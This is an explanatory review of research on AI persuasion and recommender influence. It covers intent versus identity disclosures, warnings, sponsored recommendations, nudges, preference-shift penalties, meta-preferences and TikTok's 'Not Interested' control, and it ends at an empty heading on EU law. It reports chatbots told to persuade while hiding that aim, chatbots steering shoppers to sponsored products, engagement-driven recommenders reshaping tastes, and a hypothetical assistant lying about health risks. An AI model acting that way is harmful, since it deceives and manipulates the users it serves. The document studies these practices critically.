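An intent disclosure is a notice that tells users what a system is trying to make them think or do, so that they don't have to guess. An identity disclosure tells them only that they are dealing with an AI. EU law has required identity disclosures for chatbots since 2 August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that compared the two kinds of disclosure with 1,500 British adults in the week before this requirement took effect.

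### One chatbot, three notices

Each participant received a policy drawn at random from a set of 60, rated it from 0 to 100, chatted with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign, and then rated it again. The chatbot was told to persuade people with facts and expert opinion, and not to tell them that it was trying to persuade them.

A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it repeating that they were talking to an AI. The rest saw the same card with an extra box that began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the policy it would promote. Below the box they could read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

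| Outcome | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Sense of being manipulated (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Looking for flaws and arguing back mentally (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Campaign's methods are acceptable (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
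| Support for penalties on the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |
| Explicitly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

(All rows except the first and last are estimates for someone who started out neutral on the policy.)

The intent disclosure cut the shift in attitudes roughly in half. Adjusted for people's starting attitudes, the reduction was 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw the disclosure argued back more but were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they didn't resist by leaving early. The experiment didn't let them ignore the chatbot altogether, as they could in real life.

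The campaign lost some goodwill, but not much. On average, even people who had read the instructions found the campaign's methods acceptable and disagreed that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them.

### Why the AI label added nothing

At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Nearly a third of the people who saw no label even remembered seeing one. People therefore learned almost nothing new from the label. Of those who did see it, 97.8% could recall it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect on persuasion of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

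This fits Friestad and Wright's model, in which people become wary when they recognise a motive or a tactic. Telling people "This is an AI" reveals neither. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr limit their conclusion to direct conversations with chatbots. Someone scrolling through a feed may not know that an AI made a particular video, so they could learn something from a label.

The result for the intent disclosure has limits too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose the 60 policies because chatbots had changed people's opinions on them in earlier research, and they tested only one model with one style of persuasion. They warn that people may get used to such notices and stop reacting to them. About a fifth of those who saw the intent disclosure couldn't correctly recall it afterwards, and the researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who did take it in.

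The notice also combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim. The experiment can't show which of these mattered.

### A general warning and a fifteen-minute tutorial

An American experiment suggests that a warning may help even without details about the particular system. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning before a political conversation with a chatbot. It said that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. It didn't reveal what this particular chatbot would do.

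Across two studies with 3,208 people, warning participants that a chatbot would try to persuade them reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second study, the general warning alone reduced the change by 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 points when people were also told which way the chatbot would argue. Both estimates are uncertain by more than three points in either direction, so the extra information might still help.

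The "about half" figure is an average of percentage reductions across topics on which people's answers moved by very different amounts. Warnings reduced the change by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, much less than the intent disclosure did in Britain. As in the DISARM experiment, some of the change may be ordinary drift in extreme answers, but this doesn't affect the comparison between warned and unwarned people.

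In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic beliefs, by contrast, a general warning that AI can be biased had almost no effect. This may be because their warning was about reliability, whereas Orchinik and Rand's was about motives. The topics may also matter. Orchinik and Rand studied political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

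The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI overall. The estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100, and the data are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 2.4 points. People seem to have become more careful in one conversation without losing much trust in the technology in general.

Training can prepare people more thoroughly. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a fifteen-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, then choose which of two replies earns more reward. They also see examples of manipulation and learn how a model can use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

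Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, and another tried to get people to give money for no particular cause. The third, a hotel recommender, helped people choose among five hotels in New York and promoted certain ones as "Featured". Participants knew they wouldn't be spending real money.

Across the three tasks, people who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot was designed to persuade them to do. The proportional drop in probability is smaller. For example, the chatbot that simply asked for money succeeded with 32.4% of the control group, and 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 22%. The overall result only just reached statistical significance, and the study was too small to establish the effect for hotels alone.

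More surprisingly, the tutorial group rated the hotel recommender as more truthful than the control group did (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7) and also as more persuasive, even though they chose the promoted hotels less often. They also spent about a third longer with it. Perhaps people who expect a recommender to promote things are less offended when it does, and choose more carefully.

The tutorial made people more resistant to both the charity chatbot and the chatbot with no cause. Among people who agreed to pay, the tutorial group gave more than the control group to the charity chatbot and less to the one with no cause, which may be a sign of better judgement. But few people agreed to pay the chatbot with no cause, so the difference could easily be chance. Fan and colleagues also can't say why the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their own AI literacy higher, but neither those ratings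 nor trust in AI predicted who resisted.

### Sponsored products

Shops and comparison sites labelled paid recommendations long before anyone labelled chatbots. *Effects of Recommendation Neutrality and Sponsorship Disclosure on Trust vs. Distrust*, a laboratory study published in *Management Science*, measured trust and distrust separately. A shopper can feel both at once, trusting a recommender's ability but doubting its motives.

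In an experiment in the United States, when a recommender favoured its sponsors and disclosed this, users trusted it less and distrusted it more than a neutral one. Disclosure therefore didn't make up for the bias. Among recommenders that favoured sponsors, trust rose only if users saw both a sponsorship disclosure and explanations of why the unsponsored products suited them. Nothing the researchers tried significantly reduced distrust. A second experiment, in Hong Kong, confirmed the main findings.

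The researchers attributed these effects to users' sense that the recommender had broken an unspoken promise. A shopper who asks for the best headphones assumes that the recommendations will be in their interest. Explanations can show that part of the list meets this expectation, which gives the shopper reason to trust it, but the shopper still has reason to be wary of the sponsored part. A company that surveyed only trust would miss this wariness and conclude that it had solved the problem.

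*Effects of Sponsorship Disclosure on Perceived Integrity of Biased Recommendation Agents* (Wang and Wang, 2019) found that disclosing sponsorship eased users' sense of a broken promise only if they already knew that sponsorship is common among recommenders. Others may have learned this from the disclosure itself. In both groups, though, disclosure made the recommender seem more transparent, which improved users' view of its integrity.

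A sponsorship label may not help users much when a product recommender can argue for its recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a large shopping experiment in which 22.4% of people chose a sponsored product when they used ordinary search. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that only put sponsored products first, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. In one version, the researchers explicitly warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored" throughout. They still concluded that disclosures modelled on those of online shops seem insufficient to make this kind of persuasion clear to people.

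The warning in the shopping experiment fell short even though it doesn't sound much weaker than Orchinik and Rand's. Perhaps people defend political opinions they already hold, whereas most shoppers have no opinion about a product they have just discovered. Shoppers also expect promotion, and may see nothing wrong with buying a promoted product that suits them. People can also miss labels. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, about half of those who used a chatbot with labelled advertisements missed the labels.

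### Nudges that survive a warning

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a pre-ticked box, that influences people without removing options or changing prices much. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "typically work best in the dark". If he were right, telling people about a nudge should make it much less effective.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this with a practice version of a form for stating what medical care people want at the end of life. Some people's forms had boxes already ticked in favour of prolonging life, and others' had boxes ticked in favour of comfort. Among people who did not know about these defaults, 46.9% chose comfort for specific treatments when it was the default, compared with 30.2% when prolonging life was. Among those who had read about the defaults beforehand, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%.

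The nudge still had an effect, but the gap shrank by around two-fifths, from about 17 percentage points to 10. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost a similar share of its effect, half. The results sound more different than they are because Loewenstein and colleagues emphasize the effect that remained, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr emphasize the reduction.

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students ten euros each and asked how much they would contribute to climate protection. Students gave an average of €1.67 without a default and €3.24 with a default of €8. With the same default, the average was €2.49 when students were told it might influence them, €2.92 when they were told its purpose, and €2.85 when they were told both. None of these reductions was statistically significant, and the notices didn't provoke reactance.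 But each group had only about forty students, so the experiment could have missed a substantial reduction. The version published in 2018 also concludes that disclosure didn't significantly change the default's effect.

Larger collections of evidence show similar results. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 23 publications with nearly 16,000 participants and found that disclosed nudges worked slightly better than hidden ones, by 0.12 SD. The advantage disappeared when the analysis included only studies that had a group without any nudge. Some of the notices also asked participants to help the researchers, which is itself a persuasive message. The safest reading is that disclosure usually doesn't make nudges much less effective, at least for defaults, which made up 88% of the results.

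People may not have understood the notices. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, points out that in several studies about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the notices. In other studies, many people had spotted the nudge without being told. In either case, a notice would change little, much like the AI label in Britain.

Disclosure may also weaken a chatbot's influence more than a default's. A default works partly because changing it takes effort, which disclosure doesn't remove. A chatbot relies on arguments, and people who know its aim can look for flaws in them. People may also share a nudge's purpose. Most people filling in the medical form wanted comfort anyway, and many of the students thought climate protection was important, whereas nobody in the British experiment had asked a campaign to change their mind.

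If this explanation is right, disclosing intent will probably have less effect in ranked feeds and product lists than in chatbots that argue, because the order of items influences people mainly by determining what they see first. In an experiment that Michaelsen reviews, an online shop listed products by carbon footprint to encourage greener purchases, and disclosing this didn't change what people chose. But this is one of the studies in which many people didn't understand the notice, so the result isn't conclusive.

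### The honest persuader's problem

Suppose a health service runs a chatbot that encourages people to get vaccinated, and a company selling a useless remedy runs one that discourages them. If neither disclosed its aim, each would move people by 12.6 points. If only the health service disclosed its aim, and the British result carried over, its chatbot would move people by 6.3 points, half as much as the company's.

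The company can also disclose falsely, for instance with a banner that reads "This assistant gives balanced information". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this danger and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Without such checks, widespread disclosure could even help dishonest persuaders, because people used to seeing notices on persuasive chatbots might assume that a chatbot without one is neutral.

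If notices were reliably checked and users knew that false ones would soon be exposed, a persuader with a respectable aim would have a reason to disclose that aim, because saying nothing would look suspicious.

Honest persuaders may also lose less than the British figures suggest. Participants in that experiment learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal from them, which may explain some of their coolness. A health service that was open from the start would have no such instructions to reveal. *Transparent by choice* reports that people comply more with defaults on websites and apps when whoever set the default volunteers its purpose. That result concerns preselected options, so it is only weak evidence about arguments.

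### Was the lost influence ever earned?

One answer to the dilemma is that a persuader that is honest about its aim loses only influence it had no right to. If people move 12.6 points when they don't know a chatbot's aim and 6.3 points when they do, the difference depended on their ignorance. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues argue, the persuader had no right to that extra influence.

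There is a good argument for disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade even when everything it says is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a policy has a 50% chance of working. A balanced adviser would present mostly favourable evidence 80% of the time if the policy works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so favourable evidence from this adviser should make the person 80% confident. A campaign's chatbot looks only for favourable evidence, so it might find enough to make its case 95% of the time if the policy works and 85% of the time if it doesn't. The same evidence from the chatbot should raise the person's confidence only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. Someone who mistakes the chatbot for a balanced adviser will be much too confident, and disclosing its intent corrects the mistake.

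But the chatbot may have deserved some of the influence it lost, because some evidence is strong whoever presents it. If the chatbot cites a large, well-run trial of a kind that would be hard to find for a bad policy, people should still give it considerable weight. In the British experiment, an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so some people may have dismissed good evidence because the chatbot had chosen it.

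On average, people who saw no notice already leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (4.63 out of 7), and the intent disclosure raised this only to 5.20. Some of the chatbot's loss of influence may have come from a change in mood or effort, if people looked for faults because they had just read a warning in a highlighted box.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment provides the clearest case against the reply. A warning that mentioned the political donations of OpenAI's head made people less likely to give up mistaken economic beliefs, yet his donations don't seem like a good reason to discount the chatbot's arguments.

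The reply is right about influence that rests on a false impression of neutrality, but it doesn't cover sound arguments that people reject because they dislike the source. None of these experiments can separate the two, because none put the same intent disclosure on both a chatbot with strong evidence and one with weak evidence. If people became more sceptical of the weak case and still accepted most of the strong one, the disclosure would be improving their judgement.

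## Which changes in a user may a system aim for?

Telling users that a system is designed to change them doesn't make the change acceptable. Any choice of what to show people affects them a little, so banning all influence is impossible. Designers therefore need a way to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, preferably before they release a system.

### Staying near a safe path

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues on preference shifts makes the most detailed technical proposal. A company would forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences over time, compare the forecast with changes it considers safe, and train the recommender to keep users' preferences close to that safe course.

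A company's logs don't record users' preferences, so the company has to infer them from choices. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what users saw and picked, so that it can estimate a user's current tastes from their history. A fixed formula, the choice model, uses this estimate to predict the user's next pick, on the assumption that people more often choose items that suit their tastes. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions match users' actual choices. To predict well over many rounds, the network has to capture how tastes change after different recommendations.

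The company can then test a new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers a list, the network predicts a choice, that choice is added to the simulated history, and the cycle repeats. Many runs give a forecast of how tastes would change. Because earlier recommenders may already have changed existing users' tastes, Carroll and colleagues also estimate what each user liked at the start and rerun the history from there.

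They don't try to define a good change. Instead, they name two paths that they consider fairly harmless and treat anything far from them as suspect. On one path, the user's initial preferences never change. The other is the natural shift, the change that would have happened without the recommender. Ideally this would describe a user who could see everything on the platform and choose freely. Nobody has data on such users, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in. The training goal becomes:

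Score = total engagement − w₁ × (distance from initial preferences) − w₂ × (distance from natural preferences)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much engagement the company will give up to stay near each path.

In the ten-round example, provocative items earned 6.0 clicks and moderate items earned 5.0. Suppose there is a single safe path, moderate items keep the viewer on it, and provocative items move the viewer's preferences 0.5 away from it. Provocative items now score 6.0 minus half the penalty weight, so any weight above 2 makes the planner choose moderate items. But the weight needed depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over twenty rounds, provocative items lead by 14 clicks to 10, so the weight would have to exceed 8.

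Carroll and colleagues measure distance differently, which makes the weight easier to set. For each round, they take the user's engagement with the chosen item and subtract the engagement it would have produced under safe-path preferences, then add up the differences. A viewer whose taste never shifted would have clicked on provocative items 3.0 times in ten rounds instead of 6.0, so the distance is 3.0 clicks and any weight above one third reverses the choice. Each extra round adds 0.3 clicks to the provocative items' lead and 0.5 to their distance, so a weight of 0.6 is enough however far ahead the system plans. However, this measure doesn't count changes in tastes the system doesn't serve. If the viewer also lost interest in gardening clips that the feed never showed, the distance would still be 3.0.

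### Results on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They represented preferences as directions on a circle, and users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage, especially at 270. Under random recommendations, preferences drifted towards 80 degrees. Recommenders without a penalty drove them towards 270 instead.

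The table shows how well each recommender's items suited users, judged by the preferences users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
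| Next-click, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the reinforcement-learning recommender scored best by the tastes it had produced and worst by the other two standards. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but many companies would disagree. A company already using a next-click recommender would lose only about 8% of its engagement by switching to the penalised one.

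With both weights at one third, the penalised score equals the average of the first three columns. The penalised recommenders trained on this score, so their high totals show that the training worked, but not that staying near these paths is good for people.

### Three problems with the penalty

A real company would have only the learned model's estimates, which can be too high. For the unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender, the model estimated the score by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the recommenders in the right order, and training entirely inside it worked almost as well, with a total of 15.52. But the simulated users followed simple rules, and the researchers knew the correct choice model. Preference estimates were still good when the researchers made the choice model somewhat wrong, but got worse when they increased the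 error. Comparing predicted clicks with real ones would expose some errors but not all, because different tastes can produce the same clicks.

The safe path isn't neutral either. A random feed shows whatever people upload most, so on the video app with a million angry football clips and two hundred on beekeeping, the "natural" path leads users towards football. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and without the app, people would still be influenced by whatever they watched or read instead.

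A penalty also blocks changes that people welcome, such as when someone discovers opera through a music app and so leaves both safe paths. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) think penalising the wrong kinds of shift is promising, but that random recommendations are a poor way to identify them. They argue that the cause of a change never shows whether it was welcome, and that the only way to learn this is to find out what users think of their own preferences.

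### Which version of the user should decide?

A change in a person may also change their opinion of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy content, but would want it if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 by his present standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximises the total of these scores will make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider this close to what recommenders do when they maximise engagement over time.

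If a system served only the preferences Bob started with, and he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and try to pull him back if he changed his mind. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes.

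Under the most cautious of the eight rules, a system is acceptable only if every version of the person that could result would rate it at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, the only system that passes does nothing. Carroll and colleagues found that each rule either allowed influence people might not want or was too cautious to be practical.

They also point out that changing the story while keeping the numbers the same can change whether the influence seems acceptable. If the conspiracy content were replaced with piano practice, which a beginner hates and a pianist loves, many people would be happy to see Bob converted. No formula based only on how much each version of Bob likes each outcome can distinguish these cases.

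### Asking people what they want to want

Meta-preferences are one way to supply the missing information. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender that had data only on the dislike would never suggest a mushroom dish.

Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. People also have preferences about how they change, and would usually rather learn something for themselves than have someone else alter their tastes without permission. A recommender that could predict an item's effect could ask the user's permission before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this with film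 classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content in advance.

Brown reached a similar view in 2026 from the philosophy of authenticity. Drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he argues that living authentically partly means acting on desires you endorse on reflection. Social media feeds work against this by design, because they learn from behaviour such as a twelve-second pause on a video, which is a poor guide to what people endorse. If Brown is right, better predictions of behaviour won't solve the problem. He doesn't show how large the gap is between what a typical user does and what they endorse, and his argument applies less to feeds that also use surveys.

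Some evidence suggests that asking people gives a system information it lacks. On the film recommender MovieLens, *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that a person's own guess about a film predicted their later rating better than all the system's signals combined. Part of this accuracy could come from people rating films consistently with their guesses. A guess about enjoyment also isn't a meta-preference, since people can correctly predict that they will enjoy a film they wish they didn't like. Users also left most of the site's requests for a guess unanswered.

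People who do answer often leave things out. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. A chatbot then interviewed some of them about the gaps. One person had asked only for sports news, and the feed built from that description was mostly soccer. When the chatbot asked which sports, the person named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% the one based on their own description, and the rest had no preference.

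The interviews also show how asking can influence the answer. Participants often repeated the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues say that such suggestions shape people's preferences, and recommend presenting them as provisional. Chat assistants may not yet be very good at helping users develop their preferences. In an online-shopping benchmark, *Beyond expert users* (2026) found that leading language models failed to do this, even though the benchmark made the task easier by assuming that users needed only one prompt to form a preference and never changed it afterwards.

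A system could also shift people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their full approval. Ashton and Franklin raise this objection themselves and say nobody knows how easy this would be. Asking people again later may not reveal the problem. Carroll and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a person whose preferences a system has locked in may say they want to stay as they are.

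Relying too heavily on users' requests is also risky. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. If those services had shown her only what she asked for, she might not have had that prompt. Brown suggests a feed could display the pattern it has found and let the user choose whether to see more of the same.

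### An app for eating less meat

Suppose Nadia eats meat at six dinners a week and joins an app to get down to two within four months. The app recommends recipes, ranks restaurant dishes and has a chat assistant that answers food questions.

Without the app, Nadia would probably have stayed at about six meat dinners, so a penalty for leaving the natural path would penalize the app for doing what she asked. Random recipes are no better as a baseline, because their effect depends on how many recipes in the collection contain meat. The penalty makes more sense if Nadia's own plan is the safe path. After two months, her plan calls for four meat dinners. If the app has got her down to one, the penalty is the same as if she had gone up to seven, because both are three dinners away from the plan.

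This requires Nadia to state her meta-preference, and "less meat" is vague. She may or may not count fish as meat. If she joined for her health, replacing beef with large amounts of cheese could defeat the purpose, but if she joined because of the climate, she may mind beef much more than chicken. The app should ask, but its questions can give her new goals, so "What made you want to eat less meat?" is safer than "Would you like to give up dairy too?"

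Reflective endorsement adds a check on how the app gets results. Suppose the chat assistant gets Nadia to two dinners on schedule by falsely telling her that her family history makes red meat especially dangerous for her. She is on her plan and has the tastes she wanted, so the result satisfies both the penalty and her stated goal, but she would probably object if she found out about the lie. Besides her approval afterwards, the check should require that the Nadia who joined could have accepted the methods and the result, because an app that had turned her into a campaigning vegan might get her approval for everything it had done. This is less strict than requiring the agreement of every possible Nadia, which would probably rule out the app.

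### What Nadia agreed to

By joining, Nadia consents to eating less meat and presumably to liking the alternatives more, but not to preferring a sponsor's veggie burgers, changing her views on farming policy or wanting to spend more time in the app. Some of these changes may happen anyway, since four months of reading about lentils could change a person's view of farming, so the app should be judged by whether its training rewards them. A change in her politics is a side effect if the training rewards progress towards her plan, whereas training that rewards time spent in the app has an aim she never agreed to. This still allows discoveries like House's, because a feed can show people unfamiliar things without being rewarded for changing them.

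Agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every method. Nadia would probably accept vegetarian dishes at the top of the list, reminders on shopping days and accurate information about health. The order of the dishes may influence her without giving her reasons, but she joined expecting it, and defaults usually keep much of their effect when people know about them. False claims are different, because she can't meaningfully agree to a method that works only if she doesn't know about it. Slaughterhouse footage and messages designed to make her feel guilty are harder cases, since some people might want them, so the app should ask about each separately. Asking before every recipe would be too disruptive, so she has to consent to kinds of method rather than to individual messages.

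One Friday night, Nadia tells the assistant to forget the plan and find her a burger. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in the 2024 paper, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. They use the case to show that it is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later instruction. Nadia's case is easier because she never asked the assistant to refuse requests. It should find her the burger and return to the plan on Saturday. If she had asked for refusals, she could also have chosen a waiting period in advance, such as one day, to separate a craving from a change of mind. Once the day has passed, the assistant should follow her new instruction, because refusing would hold her to a wish she no longer has.

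Her consent should lapse when she reaches two dinners, because she never agreed to give up the last two. It should also lapse if her circumstances change in a way that affects her reasons, for example if a doctor tells her she is short of iron. Ashton and Franklin note that a chronic illness can change even people's meta-preferences. If a maker of meat substitutes buys the app and changes what its training rewards, the new owner should have to ask for her consent again.

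The app shouldn't treat silence as renewed consent, because people rarely revise their settings without a reminder. In *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), 15 people used YouTube Shorts for ten days with a browser extension that let them list what they wanted to see more or less of. Eight got short prompts in the feed, and the other seven had to remember to make changes themselves. People with prompts refined their preferences an average of 11.50 times, compared with 0.14 times for the others. Videos they had said they wanted made up 49.3% of what they watched, compared with 20.3% for the others. The study was very small, and the difference in what people watched may overstate the benefit, because a longer or broader list of wishes would match more videos anyway. The prompts also suggested new preferences based on what people had been watching, which could have influenced what they asked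 for.

Nadia's app could instead show her the goal she wrote when she joined and ask whether she still wants it. If she doesn't answer, it could keep offering recipes but stop favouring those without meat. That wouldn't help much if the app had already changed what she wants, so it could also ask her at the start which changes would worry her. Suppose she wrote that she didn't want to end up arguing with her parents about food. If she mentions three months later that she now argues with them every Sunday and is quite happy about it, the app should stop and show her what she wrote.

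## Which controls and laws limit steering, and do they work?

Nadia's app would pause for her input before changing her any further. Most people use recommenders without this step, so they have to rely on the law and whatever controls the platform offers.

### Pressing "Not Interested"

TikTok users who are tired of a subject can press and hold a video, or open its Share menu, and choose "Not Interested". Some users complain that this does nothing. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the control with automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app.

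Accounts with different histories get different feeds, so pressing the button on one account and comparing it with another would show little about the button's effect. Kaplan and colleagues therefore cloned accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing, then sent the same data from several new accounts, as if those accounts had watched the same videos. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

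In the main tests, each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching any on its topic and skipping the rest. Topic videos made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and betting and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the other two.

In a first test, clones of these accounts responded to cooking videos in different ways. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of a feed with no personalisation. Kaplan and colleagues generally had the accounts watch each unwanted video before rejecting it, so the button had to outweigh the sign of interest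 given by watching.

The button worked better than skipping in ten of fifteen further runs and about as well in the other five. Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching videos on their old topic again. They counted a "relapse" if such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
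|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When a user who clicked "Not Interested" on cooking videos starts watching recipes again, they have probably changed their mind and may want the recommendations to return. The same response is worse for someone who is trying to give up betting and watches a few clips in a weak moment, because those views then override their earlier request. A button that meant "don't show me this even if I watch it" would let that person express their meta-preference, which "Not Interested" can't do.

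Automated accounts are also more persistent than people. They rejected every video on the topic and never took up a new topic in its place. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who saw no improvement, because a reduction can be statistically significant and still fall short of what people expect.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, reached a less favourable conclusion in November 2026. It found that TikTok's "Not Interested" option stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Both results could be right, since Kaplan and colleagues followed each account for only a few hundred videos. But it is hard for outsiders to explain the difference because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

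### Feeling in control

A slider gives users a more precise way to steer a feed than a button. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a recommender for US political news and tested it on 102 people in late 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also saw what the system had inferred about their interests and politics on eleven topics, and could change it with sliders. The system scored each article like this:

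Score = λ × (predicted chance of an upvote) + (1 − λ) × (topic match + stance match) ÷ 2

The two matches measure how well the article fits the user's settings, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the system's own prediction gets relative to them. In an invented example, article A has a 0.9 chance of an upvote but matches of only 0.2, while article B has a 0.5 chance and matches of 0.9. With λ at 0.5, B wins by 0.70 to 0.55, so the sliders decide the order. With λ at 0.9, A wins by 0.83 to 0.54. The sliders would look the same in both cases, so a user could not easily tell that a company had set λ so high that they had little effect.

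The sliders in this study did affect the ranking, and people with them became more aware that their recommendations lacked diversity. Among people who were first shown extreme articles, those with sliders were more likely to move towards milder ones. Among people who started with milder articles, those with sliders were somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes. Both groups ended up with less politically diverse news, so control helped people get the feed they wanted but didn't protect them from a narrow one.

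In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 people try a mock-up of TikTok during interviews. It had sliders for how much each kind of personal data should count, a setting for how quickly old behaviour should stop counting, a dial for adding random videos, and modes for work or relaxation. On a five-point scale for control, participants rated the mock-up 4.51 on average, compared with 2.77 for the recommenders they normally used.

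The mock-up had no recommender behind it, so participants were judging what such a product would do if it worked. People can therefore form a high opinion of a control without seeing it have any effect. Some said that knowing the features existed made them trust the platform more, even if they never used them or weren't sure what they did. One said the many options made her think less about whether companies were selling her data. A company could therefore gain trust from controls that barely work, at least for a while. Another participant warned that frustration would deepen if the controls didn't perform as promised.

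Wu and colleagues' interviews are weak evidence that working controls raise trust. The sample was small, many participants studied or worked in technology, and they compared a new design with their general memory of existing apps. The study also had no comparison group using controls that did nothing, so it can't distinguish trust in real control from trust in the appearance of control.

Few people look for controls. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants hadn't expected their apps' settings to help, some couldn't find them, and one hadn't known they existed. In the small YouTube Shorts study, people without reminders almost never updated their stated preferences. Ready-made options may work better. Popowski and colleagues note that Bluesky users can choose among tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. A few people who build feeds can therefore give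 many others an alternative to the default one.

### What EU law requires

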